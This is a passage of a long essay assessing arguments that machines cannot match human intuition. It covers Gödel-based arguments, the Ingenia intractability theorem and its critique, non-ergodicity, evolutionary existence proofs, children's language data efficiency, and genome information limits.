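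In a 1995 reply, Chalmers thought this was the better of the two arguments, but that its flaw was the claim that I am sure my reasoning is sound. He showed that this certainty leads to a contradiction even for a reasoner who is not a machine. The contradiction arises with the sentence "I will never soundly conclude that this sentence is true." If I did soundly conclude it, it would be true, and so I would not have concluded it. I can therefore be sure that I never will. But that is what the sentence states, so I have just concluded it. The sensible response is to give up complete certainty that one's own reasoning is sound, and then Penrose's contradiction no longer follows.

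In a 1996 review of the book, the logician Solomon Feferman objected that mathematicians work by trial and error, insight and inspiration, rather than by searching mechanically through the proofs of a fixed system. Penrose could agree, but this does not help his case, because a program can also proceed by trial and error without being certain that every step is right.

Little follows from the fact that one particular reasoner cannot reach some truth. A joke from the same debate illustrates this with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true. Everyone else can see this and say so, but nobody concludes that Lucas is less intelligent than his readers.

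Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could solve. He favoured the first alternative but did not claim to have proved it. Most logicians and philosophers accept some version of this either-or claim but reject Lucas's and Penrose's attempts to prove the first alternative. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that if a human mind is a machine, it may be unable to find out which one. That would limit our self-knowledge, but it would not stop an engineer from building a machine that reasons as well as a person does.

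Without the Gödel argument, Penrose has much less reason to look for uncomputable physics in microtubules. Even if the argument were sound, it would concern only a special class of mathematical truths. It would not show that machines must be worse at most mathematics, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of solutions to 372 major open problems. The argument is even less relevant to the judgement of a nurse or an editor, whose work does not involve proving that a formal system is consistent.

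### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues consider the idea that thinking is a form of computation useful to psychology, but they reject the inference that engineers can therefore build a human-like system, and soon. They offer a formal proof that the task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes becomes impractically long as the problem gets larger. They conclude that any AI system made in the short run is at best a "decoy".

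In the proof, an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, works under idealised conditions and tries to produce a human-like program from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sets out the problem and criticises the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024).

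In the AI-by-Learning problem, Dr Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D, which fixes how likely each pair of situation and behaviour is. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, n is the length of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of those that suit s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of choosing at random. If one behaviour in four suits each situation, random choice succeeds 25 per cent of the time, and A must beat that rate by the margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. The search for A may also fail most of the time. These requirements are far weaker than matching a person, so if even meeting them were intractable, building a machine with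 human judgement from such data would be too.

To show that the task is hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work shows is NP-hard. Each example in the problem pairs a string of bits x with a single bit y. It is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts y from x every time, or no short program beats a coin toss by more than an exponentially small margin. The problem is to tell which is true.

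Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Someone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour. After enough attempts, the method will find a program that does noticeably better than chance if a perfect short program exists, but not otherwise. A test on fresh examples will distinguish the two cases, because 10,000 examples are almost always enough to tell a program that is right 52 per cent of the time from a coin toss. A fast learning method would therefore give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that no such solution exists, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learning method does either. They call this result the Ingenia theorem.

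Guerzhoy objects that D changes meaning during the proof. D consists of situations and human behaviour when the problem is described, but in the reduction it can be any distribution that an efficient program can sample. A method might learn very well from human behaviour but fail on the artificial examples that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, and so be no help with that problem. If D is arbitrary, the theorem shows that some easily computed functions are impossible to learn efficiently from examples, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

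He supports this by applying the proof to other tasks. Its mathematics contains nothing specific to people, so one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", the collection on which AlexNet succeeded in 2012. The same reasoning would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable. It would even show that learning to tell dark images from light ones is intractable, though a program need only average the brightness of the pixels. Machines can learn both tasks, so the argument must contain a mistake.

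Van Rooij and colleagues stress that their distribution D is not completely arbitrary, because an efficient program must be able to sample from it. Guerzhoy answers that this condition excludes far too little. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way nobody knows how to undo, runs quickly, so it can generate examples that meet the condition and yet look like noise to any learner. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that, and it has a great deal of structure. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people see have the regular patterns of natural images.

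This structure matters because every learner has some inductive bias, a tendency to favour certain patterns before it has seen any data. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small features all over an image, a bias that suited photographs well. No bias suits every conceivable distribution, but one might suit human behaviour. A child learns to behave like the people around her from far fewer examples than a blind search would need, so at least one learner with a suitable bias exists. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution took aeons to produce that learner and engineers have only years. That would be a serious point about the time and resources needed, but their theorem does not establish it.

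Guerzhoy also considers whether the proof could be rescued by the fact that people can carry out algorithms, which might make some human behaviour as hard to learn as a hash function. He answers that people have small working memories, so anyone doing a long calculation will write down the intermediate steps, and learning becomes much easier if the data include those steps. If someone leaves them out on purpose, the task may be impossible but uninteresting, like predicting a coded message without seeing the key. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn, and he agrees that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

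In later work, van Rooij and Guest still hold that AI systems are decoys that cannot scale up. Much of their concern is with psychologists who treat such systems as theories of the mind. According to Radboud University, where both work, they compare the systems to tide tables, which people used to predict high water long before anyone knew what caused it. The comparison is a good reason not to mistake a successful program for an explanation of human thought. But a harbour master can rely on a tide table without knowing what causes the tides, and a machine that matched human performance would be useful in the same way.

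### What "NP-hard" means after October 2026

The belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution is a conjecture, and in October 2026 a stronger conjecture about them turned out to be false. It concerned 3-SAT, the best-known NP-hard problem. The problem is to decide whether any guest list satisfies every one of a set of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away". With n possible guests there are 2^n lists, so checking every list for 100 guests would take about 10^30 steps.

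Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. If c were 0.1, for example, every ten extra variables would double the work. The hypothesis made precise the common remark that NP-hard problems take exponential time.

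An internal Claude model found an algorithm that breaks this limit on 16 October, with no human input, as Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records. OpenAI's model found one independently, and the company announced it on 26 October. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that matters much less, OpenAI's algorithm takes 2 to the power of a constant times

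n · log log n / √(log n)

steps. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c.

The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant set to 1, it is 1 at 65,536 variables, so there is no saving. It falls to a half only at 2^256 variables, or about 10^77. The actual algorithm is even less practical. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

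So an NP-hard problem need not take exponential time, and proving that learning is NP-hard does not prove that it takes exponential time. The Ingenia theorem relies only on the weaker assumption that no method solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of n. The new algorithm's running time still grows faster than any such power. Whether a polynomial-time method exists is essentially the P versus NP question, which remains open.

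The new algorithm also does not speed up NP-hard problems in general. Fortnow notes that it brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2^n steps.

The episode does weaken one reason for believing that P and NP differ, which is that many people have looked for fast algorithms and failed. A draft from about 2024, which appears in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), gives this reason but adds that it is not mathematical evidence. People had also failed to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years. There are other reasons to think that P and NP differ, including that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. But a claim that machines can never learn something should not rest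 on failed searches. The main gap in the Ingenia theorem is the one Guerzhoy found, and it would remain even if someone proved that P and NP differ.

### Non-ergodic minds and surroundings

Landgrebe and Smith argue in their 2022 book that the brain and the world around it are complex systems, whose behaviour never settles into the stable patterns that a mathematical model needs. In their October 2026 essay, they base the formal version of this argument on ergodicity. They do not claim that learning would take too long.

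Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, the average of 6,000 rolls of a fair die will be close to 3.5 whether one person makes all the rolls or 6,000 people roll once each.

The exact definition applies to a system whose states have probabilities that stay the same as the system evolves. The system is ergodic if every set of states that it never enters or leaves has a probability of either 0 or 1. In other words, the states do not divide into separate regions with no way across. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in such a system, for almost every starting state x,

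[f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(T^(n−1)x)] / n → E[f]

as n grows. Here f is any measurable quantity with a finite average, T moves the system forward one step, and E[f] is the average of f over all states. A process is non-ergodic for a quantity if the average along one history fails to settle down, or settles on something other than the overall average.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so her expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical gambler has about as many good rounds as bad ones, and one of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so she loses about 5 per cent each time.

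If many gamblers start with £100 each, their average wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,150, while the typical gambler has 52 pence. Only about 14 per cent have more than they started with, and a few enormous fortunes account for the high average. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge how any one player was likely to fare.

A machine-learning program's average error on its training examples is a good guide to its future errors only if the future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. A difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. Hospital records up to 2018, for example, contain no cases of Covid-19, so a program's low error on those records would not guarantee low error on patients in 2020. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so that future cases will always include something the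 training distribution lacked. They infer that no sample of human behaviour can be adequate and that machines will never have general intelligence.

The gamble does not support such a strong conclusion, because the process is non-ergodic and yet very easy to model. The calculation above took a few lines. A program could also work out that a player who stakes a quarter of her wealth each round multiplies her wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, and so typically gains about 0.6 per cent a round. An even simpler case is a bag holding a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin. Someone draws one coin and keeps tossing it for ever. The process is non-ergodic, since the share of heads is either 0 or 1 while the average over both coins is a half, but a learner can predict every later toss after seeing the first.

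Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this reply, writing that the simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack recurrent patterns. Their conclusion then depends on people and their surroundings having too few such patterns to learn from, which being non-ergodic does not establish. Whether a learner can cope depends on how much of the past carries over and how quickly the learner can adjust to what is new. The lack of a guarantee also does not prove that a learner will fail. Some experienced doctors correctly judge the first patient with a new disease, although no theorem guarantees that they will.

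The main difficulty for the argument is that the human brain, as Landgrebe and Smith accept, responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". They call this ability intelligence. When their book came out, the University at Buffalo reported Smith's claim that the brain discovers the rules of activities in open environments "every day", and the two maintained that nobody could engineer a machine to rival even a crow. They are materialists, so they believe that some physical systems cope with a non-ergodic world. The argument therefore needs a further reason why no computer could do so.

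Their reason is again that nobody could obtain an adequate model of the brain. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would still face the problem of forecasting an open world. But a person also has only one history and faces the same problem. If the simulation responded to events as the original brain would, it would cope equally well, and nobody would have to forecast the world for it.

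Landgrebe and Smith's argument against copying the brain is therefore about what modellers can achieve, and Rapaport finds that it shows only a practical impossibility. They claim a logical impossibility, and compare it to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. That proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction, but Rapaport finds nothing similar in their book. He finds descriptions of current methods that fall short. He also finds an appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg on whether mathematics could change enough, but a physicist before Newton might equally have ruled out calculus.

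Rapaport's other main objection is that they set the standard too high. For self-driving cars, they ask for the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which human drivers do not have. Rapaport suggests asking instead whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total. He also argues that every model leaves something out, and is usable because it does. A hot-air balloon pilot does better knowing the temperature and pressure of the gas than the position of every atom. People also act on incomplete models of the world, so a machine with incomplete models might act as well as people do.

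Landgrebe and Smith warn that the errors of approximate models grow exponentially. This is a problem for anyone who makes one forecast and never updates it, but a driver checks the road every second and corrects her course, and a machine with a camera can do the same. The warning has more force where feedback is slow, as in hiring, because circumstances may have changed by the time an error shows up.

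In the second edition of their book, they add that machines cannot acquire practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness and guides most of what people do, because no relevant training data could ever exist. If they are right, this would affect intuition most. But a machine can learn without records of what people did by acting and observing the results, as programs trained by reinforcement learning do, though doing this in the physical world may be slow, expensive or dangerous.

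Distribution shift remains a serious practical problem, and a high score on familiar cases is weak evidence of good judgement in unfamiliar ones. Landgrebe and Smith are confident that a learning system cannot stay reliable while its circumstances keep changing, and they predict that machines will fail on sequences of words or symbols that are absent from their training material. The prediction is false in that general form, since the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis was absent from the models' training material. However, a computer can check a proof line by line, and the rules of mathematics stay the same from year to year. The prediction could still hold for work such as choosing staff or advising a patient, where circumstances change and nobody can check the answer immediately.

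## How much of human intuition evolution built in

Natural selection produced the brain without a plan, by preserving variants that left more offspring. The brain copes with a changing world well enough that even Landgrebe and Smith use it as their standard of intelligence. Some writers conclude that people, who can plan, should be able to build something as good. Others think that hundreds of millions of years of selection gave the brain useful features that no programmer yet knows how to copy.

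### Evolution as an existence proof

In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and he thought intelligent animals should give us similar confidence that intelligent machines are possible. Chalmers later argued that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, without a miracle, and that if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

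The existence of brains shows that a physical system can be intelligent. The argument from evolution goes further and is meant to show that such a system is also not too hard to find, since evolution produced one without foresight. It therefore bears on Turing's worry about the program, which the physical Church–Turing thesis does not settle.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two ways of completing the argument. One is that if blind selection could solve the problem, clever engineers can probably solve it too, by any method. The other is that engineers could rerun selection on fast computers. Both depend on the assumption that the evolution of human intelligence was not a freak event.

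### The selection effect

Suppose workable designs for intelligence are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces it. The inhabitants of that planet would look back on a history in which evolution succeeded, just as they would if intelligence arose on most planets with life. Planets where evolution failed have nobody to notice the failure. So we can't tell how likely intelligence was to evolve just from the fact that we did.

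Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in one of those ten rooms after heads, but only 1 per cent are after tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which cancels the advantage of heads, so the two are equally likely.

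The Self-Indication Assumption favors the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily over the hypothesis that it was a freak event by a factor of about 10^1000, because easy evolution produces so many more observers like us. This would outweigh almost any biological evidence. But under the same assumption, anyone who gives any initial chance to a universe with infinitely many such observers must become certain of it. A person who finds that hard to accept has to look for evidence that our existence did not already guarantee we would find.

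Other clever animals provide evidence that the path from a simple nervous system to a complex brain isn't extraordinarily hard. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve good memories, visual communication and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. These cases count as evidence because our existence as observers required only our own line of descent to succeed.

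The evidence has gaps concerning both the origin of nervous systems and the emergence of human-level intelligence. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so their origin could have taken enormous luck. Human-level intelligence has also appeared only once, although people may have prevented a second case by occupying the niche first. Octopus intelligence might also be of a kind that cannot be extended to human thought, much as a chess program's methods do not extend to most other tasks.

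The timing of evolution is a further clue. The economist Robin Hanson imagined someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and considered only the attempts that succeed. Even if one lock would normally take a million years, successful attempts open it in 12 to 18 minutes on average, about the same as any other hard lock. The time left over at the end is also about as long as one hard step. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, so its history has room for only a handful of steps that were each unlikely to happen at all. With seven such steps, only 21 per cent of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. It is also very unlikely that more than one of these steps happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

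The physicist Brandon Carter had drawn a gloomier conclusion from the same dates. Intelligence took most of Earth's habitable period to appear. If it usually arose quickly, we would expect to find ourselves much earlier in the planet's life, so Carter inferred that it never arises on most planets like Earth. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this counts against very easy evolution. They conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the argument, though its support is only moderate unless one adopts the Self-Indication Assumption. That seems right for the evolution from worms to apes, but we can infer little from our existence about how easily neurons or the final step to human thought evolved.

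### The cost of repeating the search

If evolution was not exceptionally lucky, we can estimate how much computing it would take to repeat its search. Shulman and Bostrom count only animals with nervous systems, since an engineer has no need to reinvent the living cell. They start with 10^19 insects and give each a fruit fly's 10^5 neurons, which makes 10^24. Multiplying by ten for all other animals gives 10^25 neurons alive at any one time. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 floating-point operations for each second it simulates. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life:

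10^25 neurons × 10^3 operations per second × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOP/s.

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44. The top of the range comes from detailed neuron models that need up to 10 million times as much computing as the simple model. The least demanding models they mention need a thousandth as much as the simple model. The same calculation then gives 10^34, so their lower figure of 10^31 is smaller than their inputs imply.

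The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, managed 10^16 FLOP/s, which was 10^21 times too slow. Computing power per dollar was then growing tenfold about every 6.7 years, and at that rate the gap would take 140 years to close. Supercomputers passed 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022, which is still 10^19 times too slow.

Engineers might need far less trial and error than evolution did, because natural selection is an inefficient way to produce intelligence. It favours whatever leaves more offspring, and a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from an ability to learn. Much selection acts on the competition between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, set tests of steadily increasing difficulty and stop hopeless trials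 early.

Nobody knows how much computing this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could cut the requirement by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25. The largest saving would bring 10^37 FLOP/s down to 10^12, which a laptop can manage, but the smallest would leave the search hopeless. They doubt that the savings would be large enough to make the search feasible. The search might also need extra computing to simulate a world, since animals evolved in the real one.

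Modern AI training algorithms calculate which way to shift each weight. Natural selection has no such guide, and whether an animal leaves offspring depends on all its traits at once, as well as on luck. The figure of 10^37 is therefore an estimate of what one very inefficient method needs, and it is too low even for that method if Earth was a lucky planet. We can infer little from it about what the most efficient method would need.

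### Old skills and new ones

The amount of searching evolution did also suggests that it may have left the brain with valuable features. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or pass intelligence tests at an adult level, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that our ancestors had been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so selection had refined those skills until they felt effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because we do it badly.

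Sutskever similarly thought evolution might have supplied much of what people need for vision and movement. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated training, but that teaching one a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person learns it "seems very out of reach". He also recalled that at five he could recognise cars well enough for driving, even though a child that age is mostly at home and sees little variety.

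Experiments with infants provide some evidence that evolution built in part of human intuition. In 1991 Mark Johnson and colleagues reported that newborns in their first hour of life, who had had almost no chance to learn what a face looks like, followed a moving face-like pattern further with their eyes than a scrambled one. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a box, then raised a screen in front of it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to swing through the space the box occupied than when it stopped where the box should have been. This suggests that they expected a hidden object to stay in place and be solid. But five months is long enough to learn something about objects, and some psychologists have explained the longer looking by simpler preferences, so this is weaker evidence of an inborn expectation than the newborn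 result.

An inherited head start helps most with the intuitions our ancestors needed, such as sensing that a stranger is angry or that a branch will not hold. It cannot include anything specific about X-rays or manuscripts, so a radiologist's intuition must come from training, perhaps helped by inherited vision. Evolution's contribution to that kind of judgement would have to be a better way of learning.

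### Built-in reward signals

Evolution may have given people a built-in signal of how well they are doing as they learn. Simple reinforcement learning has to wait for the final result, whereas a value function estimates along the way how things are likely to turn out. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing, for example, knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever thought that the emotional signal evolution gave people is useful in so many situations because it is simple. He gave hunger as an example of a signal that now misleads people because food is plentiful.

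This raises the problem of how genes could specify a reward for things that did not exist when the genes evolved. For example, a person can feel ashamed of a mistake on a podcast, though our ancestors had no podcasts. Marblestone discussed with Patel a possible answer from Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out largely blank, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets goals and rewards.

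Marblestone's example was a fear of spiders. The steering subsystem has simple senses of its own, including a visual area below the cortex that can detect faces and threats without training. If something small, dark and fast moves towards the body, an inborn circuit triggers a flinch. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from whatever happened just before it. This predictor gets its inputs from the cortex, which holds the person's learnt concepts, so it can learn to respond to the word "spider" or to a remark that there is one on the person's back. Evolution only has to supply the crude detector, the flinch and a way of learning to predict it. The same mechanism could link an inborn sense of shame to the opinion of a scientist the person has never met.

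Some anatomical evidence supports this division. Researchers who catalogued the cell types of the mouse brain found many more kinds of unusual, specialised cell in the regions Byrnes assigns to steering than in the cortex. That is what one would expect if genes wire the steering circuits individually and build the cortex by repeating a pattern. But the finding doesn't show what the circuits do, and Marblestone called the theory "very speculative".

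Nothing in this account requires living tissue. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (Page, 2026) sets out a separate hypothesis that any adaptive system needs six operations, including valence (evaluating things as good or bad for the system), and suggests that some faults of current AI come from their absence. On this view, engineers would have to supply the missing operations, but could do so in any material. The hypothesis still needs testing.

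### The words a child hears

Whatever evolution contributed, people seem to learn from much less data than machines do. This sample efficiency is easiest to measure in language, where one can count words. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, put a child's input at under 100 million words and say that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, cite studies in which children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. At that rate, a child would need 100,000 years to hear a trillion words, and developers train current models on trillions.

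Estimates of how many words a child encounters vary. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) puts the total at 10 million in the first two to five years of life and 100 million by age 12. Large language models are trained on at least a thousand times more than even the larger figure.

The raw ratio exaggerates the difference in one respect, because a large model's trillions of words also teach it dozens of languages and much law, chemistry and programming, which no five-year-old knows. A fairer comparison is to train a model on about as many words as a child receives and test what it has learnt. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in the BabyLM challenge, which limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of text.

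The usual test of grammar, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Bazin and colleagues found that the best model scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual adults score about 90 per cent, and their combined answers score 96 per cent. So on common constructions, a model trained on as much language as a child gets scores close to an individual adult.

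It does much worse on rarer constructions, which linguists have long used to argue that children are born with some knowledge of grammar. To turn "the cook who is late is sorry" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front: "is the cook who is late sorry?" Moving the first "is" produces nonsense, so a learner has to grasp the structure of the sentence to know which one to move. Models trained on up to 50 million words scored barely above chance on forming questions, and more text did not help. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a wider set of such constructions.

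Other abilities are weaker still. The leading entries in the 10-million-word class on 8 September 2026, listed in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), scored between 36 and 41 per cent on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would give 37.5. Children can learn about such things by handling them, so the scores reflect the limits of text as much as those of the learner. The organisers have also tried pairing text with pictures, but *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models remain difficult to train. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for a child's everyday physical experience.

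Charpentier and colleagues also found that models trained on so little text do not reliably learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, as large models routinely do. The ability seems to appear only after training on billions of words, so a machine may need a great deal of data before it can learn quickly. Something similar could be true of people if we count what evolution supplied before birth.

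One rule of the challenge favours machines by letting a model read its text ten times, so an entrant with 100 million words of text can see a billion words in all. Some people reply that children also replay experiences in memory. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that a person replaying a memory is usually not attending to anything new, so the replay replaces new experience rather than adding to it.

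Developers can make up for some missing data with more computing. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained larger models repeatedly on the same data, limited the size of the weights, and pooled the predictions of several models in an ensemble. They estimated that with unlimited computing, this approach would match their standard method using about a fifth of the data. In Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens matched the performance that normally takes a billion. That tenfold saving is large for a few weeks' work. It would narrow a gap of 1,000 to 10,000 times to 100 to 1,000 times if the two figures were comparable, but they measure different things.

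Bazin and colleagues also found that models did about equally well whether they trained on talk with children or on Wikipedia. This suggests that the models learn differently from children, because one would expect the kind of speech children hear to help a model that learnt as they do. Either children have different inductive biases from the models, or they pick up something in the situation that a transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking.

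### What fits in a genome

Evolution is unlikely to explain the gap by having done the equivalent of a language model's training, because the genome is probably too small to pass the results on to a baby. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the information in human DNA with the information needed to describe the brain's wiring.

The genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the total is about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and at least 10^14 connections. To list the connections one must name the neuron at the far end of each, and picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. The list therefore needs

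10^14 × 37 ≈ 4 × 10^15 bits,

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The list doesn't even include the strengths of the connections, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Marblestone pointed out how many genes we share with yeast, which needs them simply to be a living cell.

The worm *C. elegans* has a nervous system small enough that its genes could in principle specify every connection. It has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections. Listing the connections at 9 bits each takes 63,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million. Human genes can specify only rules for growing connections, such as which kinds of cell should connect and how experience should strengthen those connections. The rest of the detail must come from learning or from chance, and some of it may not matter.

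Zador thought that animals owe most of their abilities to inborn wiring rather than clever learning, since a colt walks within hours of birth and a spider hatches ready to hunt. Genes can produce such abilities through compact rules, just as a short program can print a very long pattern. The genome is too small to hold a table of the brain's connections, or anything like the trained weights of a large language model, but it has plenty of room for reward signals. Patel suggested that each signal might take a single line in a programming language, with perhaps a thousand lines in all. At 80 characters a line, that is 640,000 bits, about a ten-thousandth of the genome.

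A computer program that did the same job as the genome might have to be longer than 750 megabytes, because genes work inside a cell that already exists and chemistry does much of the building. A programmer might have to write out the parts of that chemistry that affect how a brain learns. Still, the genome is the part that selection changed, so its size limits how much evolution could have added.

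### Why a short rule can be hard to find

Even if evolution's contribution is compact, engineers may not discover it soon, because a short rule can still be hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key is only 16 bytes long, but someone guessing it at random would have to choose among about 3 × 10^38 possibilities. There are 2^1000, or about 10^301, different programs only 1,000 bits long.

People searching for learning rules do more than guess. A search goes quickly if a nearly right answer works nearly as well as the right one, because each improvement then helps find the next. An encryption key can't be found this way, because a guess with 127 of the 128 bits correct works no better than one with none correct. Good reward signals could be similarly hard to find if several have to work together, or if a good one shows its value only after years of learning. An engineer would then have to train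 a whole system to test each idea.

The history of life suggests that much of the path to human intelligence was gradual, since several lines of animals followed part of it. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how this path could still contain a hidden hard step. In its model, intelligence has an easy part, which selection can improve gradually, and a hard part, which appeared by luck and replaced a cruder mechanism that did a similar job. The easy part then kept improving around it. This would fit both the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees and the limit of about one hard step since they separated. The model is hypothetical and does not identify any real gene or circuit.

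Marblestone leaned towards a less discouraging account. He thought a mouse's cortex was already much like a human one, and that our ancestors mainly gained more of it, along with social instincts that made a large cortex useful. For example, learning from an elder how to make a spear is far quicker than working it out alone. If he is right, evolution needed few new mechanisms to get from a mouse-like brain to a human one. Which of the two accounts is right matters a great deal for forecasting AI, but we can't tell from the fossil record or the size of the genome.

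### A cost or a ceiling

People who say that intuition rests on optimisations "not yet understood" may mean that machines will need more data or computing power to match it, or that they can never match it. The evidence from evolution supports the first claim. Without the brain's learning rules, developers use perhaps a thousand times as much text, and they might need 10^37 FLOP/s to find those rules by repeating natural selection. Sutskever similarly thought that anything one could do with value functions one could also do without them, "just more slowly".

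To prove that evolved intuition limits what AI can do, someone would have to show that an evolved rule does something no machine could do by any method. It isn't enough that the rules are old or that we know little about them. Evolution built them through small changes to DNA, and there is no sign that it used anything beyond ordinary physics and chemistry.

For some judgements, though, a machine that needs more examples than a person does can't get them. Developers can generate millions more games of chess or programming exercises, but they can't generate more patients with a disease that has affected forty people, or more financial crises like the last one. If a person can learn something useful from so few cases and a machine needs a thousand times as many, the machine will stay behind, however much money is spent, until someone finds a better way for it to learn.

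## How much computation the brain does

More computing can partly make up for less efficient learning, as developers found when they trained large models repeatedly on a small amount of text. How much computing a machine would need depends partly on how much the brain does. Turing took up the brain's computing as the second question in his argument, and he answered it mainly by estimating the brain's storage. Modern estimates usually count operations per second. They depend heavily on how much computation it takes to imitate a single neuron, because the brain has nearly a hundred billion of them.

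### What one neuron computes

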